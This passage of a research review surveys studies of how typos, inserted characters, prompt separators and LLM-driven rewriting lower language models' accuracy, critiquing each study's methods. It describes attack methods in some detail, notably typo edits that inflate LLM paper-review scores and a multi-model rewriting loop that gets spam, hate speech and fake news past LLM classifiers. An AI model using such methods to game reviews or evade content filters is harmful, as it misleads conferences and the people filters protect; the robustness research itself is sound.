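Zhuo and colleagues tested how much a misspelling hurts accuracy just by splitting a word into unfamiliar tokens. They left the text intact but fed it to the models one character per token. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. Cutting each word at a random point before tokenizing it lowered both models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0%, so larger models seem better at handling unfamiliar tokens.

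Inserted characters do much more damage when they share a token with real letters. When the researchers inserted a visible "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved just 3.2% of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokenizer had often merged a single A with the letters beside it. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, one A was no longer more harmful than two.

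The researchers also suspected that the models first write out a clean copy of the problem and then solve that. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a copy in 67% of its responses. Those responses were correct 50% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. This could mean only that some problems are easier both to restore and to solve, so the researchers then told the model to remove the meaningless characters first. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and to 78.8% when the prompt included a worked example. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction alone and to 50.8% with the example. Writing out a copy therefore helps, though with three invisible characters Qwen3-30B reached only 8.5% even with the worked example. Writing out a copy also helped with lightly shuffled text, but not consistently with typos.

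It can't be the whole explanation, because the models don't restore words letter by letter. They write "the" as a single token, so they must already have recognised the word. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the tolerance of shuffling to rotary position embedding, a way of encoding word order that gives neighbouring tokens similar positions, but they didn't test this. The Llama models also use rotary embedding, and they handled shuffled text much worse than DeepSeek's models did.

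### Misspellings chosen for one model and shown to another

Zhuo and colleagues placed all their edits at random, but in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) chose theirs with TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug. They attacked three models on 285 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. The attacker could see the probability of each answer letter and could misspell the question and the instruction, but not the answers.

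They then took the questions altered to fool each model and gave them to the other two. Each row of the second table shows accuracy on questions altered to fool the model named on the left.

| Questions altered to fool | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen2-7B | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 74% | 61% |

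The model under attack lost between 8 and 15 points. The other two, given the same misspellings, lost between 0 and 5, and less than 3 on average. Choosing the edits for a particular model therefore made them about four times as harmful to it. Random misspellings would probably have harmed the other two models even less, since the chosen ones fell on important words.

Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude instead that character-level noise has little effect on current models. They base this partly on a comparison with BAE, which substitutes words and lowered the target models' scores by 12 to 22 points. But BAE's substitutions often reverse the meaning of the text. DeepWordBug also misses many misspellings that would fool a model, as Charmer's results on Llama 2 showed. The experiment therefore shows only that these models are fairly robust to DeepWordBug, not to misspellings in general.

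Larger models weren't clearly safer. Under the same attack, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision each lost 8 points. The study also lists Qwen2-7B as losing nothing when attacked alongside Qwen2-1.5B, but those figures are probably a copying error, because they match the ones for Qwen2-7B when Llama-3.1-8B was the target.

### Typos that raise a paper's review score

*Breaking the Reviewer* tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, a task where a paper's author has an obvious motive to cheat. The experimenters gave papers to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1, and asked each model for a short review and eight scores from 1 to 10 for qualities such as originality and clarity. The attacker tried to raise the total score.

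Ranking every word in a paper would take thousands of queries, so the attacker asks the model to review the unaltered paper, finds strings that the review and the paper share, and edits only those parts, considering at most 50 words. The experimenters tested DeepWordBug and the punctuation attack of Formento and colleagues, which here produced words like "c&onjunction". They counted an attack as successful if the paper's total score rose by at least one point out of 80. These are the results for 523 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

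| Model | DeepWordBug: success | Average rise | Queries | Punctuation: success | Average rise | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 3.44 | 43 | 85% | 3.44 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 4.41 | 51 | 87% | 4.05 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 2.56 | 52 | 77% | 2.52 | 66 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% | 3.55 | 55 | 87% | 3.59 | 69 |

An average rise of four points is half a point on each of the eight scores, which could matter to a paper near the cut-off. But the typos may not have caused all of the rise. The experimenters ran the models at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the output, so the same paper can score differently from run to run. An attacker who makes 50 queries and keeps the best result will see the total rise even if the edits do nothing. If the total for an unaltered paper varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best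 of 50 runs would be about 3.4 points above the average, roughly the rise in the table.

*Breaking the Reviewer* doesn't report the right control, which would be to submit the unaltered paper 50 times and keep the highest total. It reports a statistical test showing that scores were higher after the attacks, but picking the best of many noisy scores would pass that test too. An author couldn't benefit from a score that was high only by chance, because the conference would run the model again and get a new random result.

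Two very different attacks had similar success rates, which is another reason to suspect that noise played a large part. The experimenters also tested two word-substitution attacks and one that rewrites whole sentences in a biblical style. The punctuation attack changed under 1% of the characters in the sentences it touched, while the biblical rewriting changed more characters than the sentences contained. Against GPT-4o-mini, the punctuation attack succeeded 85% of the time and the biblical rewriting 89%. If the edits caused most of the successes, such different amounts of editing should have produced more different results.

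The study also tested whether 31 graduate students could spot the changes. Shown an original paper and an altered one, 55% couldn't tell them apart when the attack was DeepWordBug, and 41% couldn't when it was the punctuation attack. Those who did choose were right 62% of the time for DeepWordBug and 88% for punctuation. When told that a paper contained such an attack, the students found the altered paragraph in 96% of cases for DeepWordBug and 69% for punctuation.

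### Rewriting by another language model

An attacker can also use language models to carry out the whole attack. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes two such attacks, which see only the target's labels. In the stronger one, Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the target gave the text its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text, and a third carries them out. A fourth rates how similar the result is to the original. If the rating is too low or the target still gives the correct label, the models use this feedback to try again, for up to eight rounds. The simpler attack, Static Deceptor, leaves out the first two models and gives the rewriting model fixed instructions.

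The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified text from a prompt, without task-specific training. In the main tests, the researchers also used the target model for every role in the attack. They compared this attack with PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model adds typos or random characters, substitutes synonyms or paraphrases the text, without analyzing the target's answer. The table gives success rates.

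| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 25.3% | 1.0% | 63.5% | 0% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0% | 61.3% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 1.2% | 100% | 0% |

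With GPT-4o, the dynamic attack cost about 7 cents per text and the static attack about 1.5 cents. Attacks generated with GPT-4o also fooled Llama-3-70B, with success rates between 48% and 93%, so the attacker doesn't need to use the same model as the target.

PromptAttack almost always failed, which suggests that a few unguided typos or synonyms rarely change these models' answers. The guided attacks could rewrite the whole text, so their success doesn't show that they found better edits of the same size.

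The new label may also have been correct for many of the rewrites. Sultana and colleagues looked through them and found that the hateful and toxic messages had become less aggressive. The spam often had placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, and some of the fake news now had a fictional setting. The researchers point out that a spammer could put the links back, but that might also bring back the spam label. Some of Static Deceptor's successes against Llama-3-70B were only short fragments of the original, but the similarity checker had still rated them highly.

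This casts doubt on the transfer results too. GPT-4o's successful rewrites fooled separate, smaller classifiers between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hate-speech rewrites did so every time. The researchers take this as a sign of a strong attack, but one would expect the same result if the messages were no longer very hateful.

The rewrites read naturally, so a filter for odd-looking text missed at least 91% of the dynamic attack's results when set to reject 1% of ordinary texts. Paraphrasing each message before classification restored the correct label for at most a quarter of them.

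### Changing the prompt instead of the text

Language models are also sensitive to the wording and punctuation of the prompt. *PromptRobust* (2023), an early benchmark, applied typo and synonym attacks to prompts. Prompts for multiple-choice tests usually include a few solved questions as examples, and *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between these examples. It tested 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives accuracy on MMLU.

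| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% |

GPT-4o's gap of 46 points is the largest, but it comes mostly from the question mark, which alone accounts for more than half of the variance among its 30 scores. Most other separators gave results near the average. The test conditions may also have made the models look weaker than they are. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 52% with its best separator, while Dubrovsky and colleagues measured 69% for it on their own sample of MMLU questions.

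Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt sometimes helped a great deal. On a test of common-sense questions, it raised Llama-3.1-70B's average from 52.2% to 77.8%. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on text with varied separators did not help.

A spammer writes only the message, so he can't change the separator that the spam filter's operator puts between the examples in the prompt. A bad prompt also lowers accuracy on many texts at once, so the operator can discover the problem by testing a few prompts on labelled messages, and can fix it once for all future messages. Such a test would hardly reveal a message edited to get past the filter, because that message may be the only one affected. People who publish comparisons of models are the ones with a motive to choose a harmful separator. By changing only this character, Su and colleagues could put any of the models they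 ranked in first place.

Training can reduce prompt sensitivity but has not removed it. According to *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026), *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov and colleagues, 2025) compared remedies for small prompt changes, such as different separators, and mostly covered remedies applied while the model is running. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested training methods on larger changes of wording, using two Llama and two Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The simplest method, showing the model many phrasings but only one per training batch, generally did as well as more elaborate ones. It raised the smallest Llama model's score on its worst phrasing from 0.21 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match with the expected answer. With every method, a gap of 40% to 57% remained between the best and worst phrasings.

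The prompt that works best on average is not the best one for every text. In a related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that 54% of the variability in a model's results on individual examples came from how the prompt's phrasing interacted with the example.

### Brittlebench and the newer commercial models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on newer models. Word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words, damage the question itself and so resemble an altered message. Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

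| Model | Word-level changes | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |

The two commercial models had mostly overcome the sensitivity to padding, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 20 points, but they had improved much less on damaged words. GPT-5 lost as much as models a tiny fraction of its likely size, though the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning and it might do better with more. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss across three harmful word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4. Smaller tests of Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral showed similar patterns. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025,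 so current models may do better.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of a question and how much from its difficulty. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of it. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term, difficulty, is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second, form, is large when the same question gets right answers in some versions and wrong ones in others. Suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each, and gets one question right every time and the other right twice. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from difficulty and 0.125, or two thirds, comes from form.

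Form accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its answers counts as sensitivity to form. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy. If a model finds nearly every question easy, differences in difficulty contribute little variance, and a few errors caused by typos can account for much of the rest.

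### Random noise and searched edits

These experiments measure three different things. Let e(x, d) be 1 if the model gets text x wrong after change d, and 0 if it gets it right. Then

average over x and d of e(x, d) ≤ max over d of [average over x of e(x, d)] ≤ average over x of [max over d of e(x, d)]

The left quantity is the error rate under random changes. The middle one is the error rate when the single change that does the most harm overall is applied to every text. The right one is the error rate when an attacker picks the worst change for each text separately.

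The success rate of an attacker who searches for the right edit for each text can be much higher than the error rate from random edits. For example, if there are 100 texts and 100 possible edits, and each edit fools the model on exactly one text, a different one for each edit, then a random edit causes an error 1% of the time. Applying any single edit to all the texts also gives a 1% error rate, but an attacker who can search for the right edit for each text succeeds every time.

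Zhuo and colleagues measured the first quantity. Su and colleagues' worst separators and Brittlebench's losses are close to the second. Attacks with DeepWordBug and Charmer give an estimate of the third, which is usually too low because a search can miss edits that would have worked. A model can therefore read scrambled text very well and still be easy to fool if most texts have a few harmful edits and the attacker can make enough queries to find them.

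The amount of editing also differs. The mildest typos in the maths experiment changed almost a third of the eligible words, with four edits in each. Charmer needed fewer than four edits on average to make Llama 2 misclassify a whole film review. Brittlebench tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with typos applied without searching for the most damaging ones in each question. An attacker who could choose among the same changes for each question would do at least as much damage, but the benchmark does not show how much more is possible.
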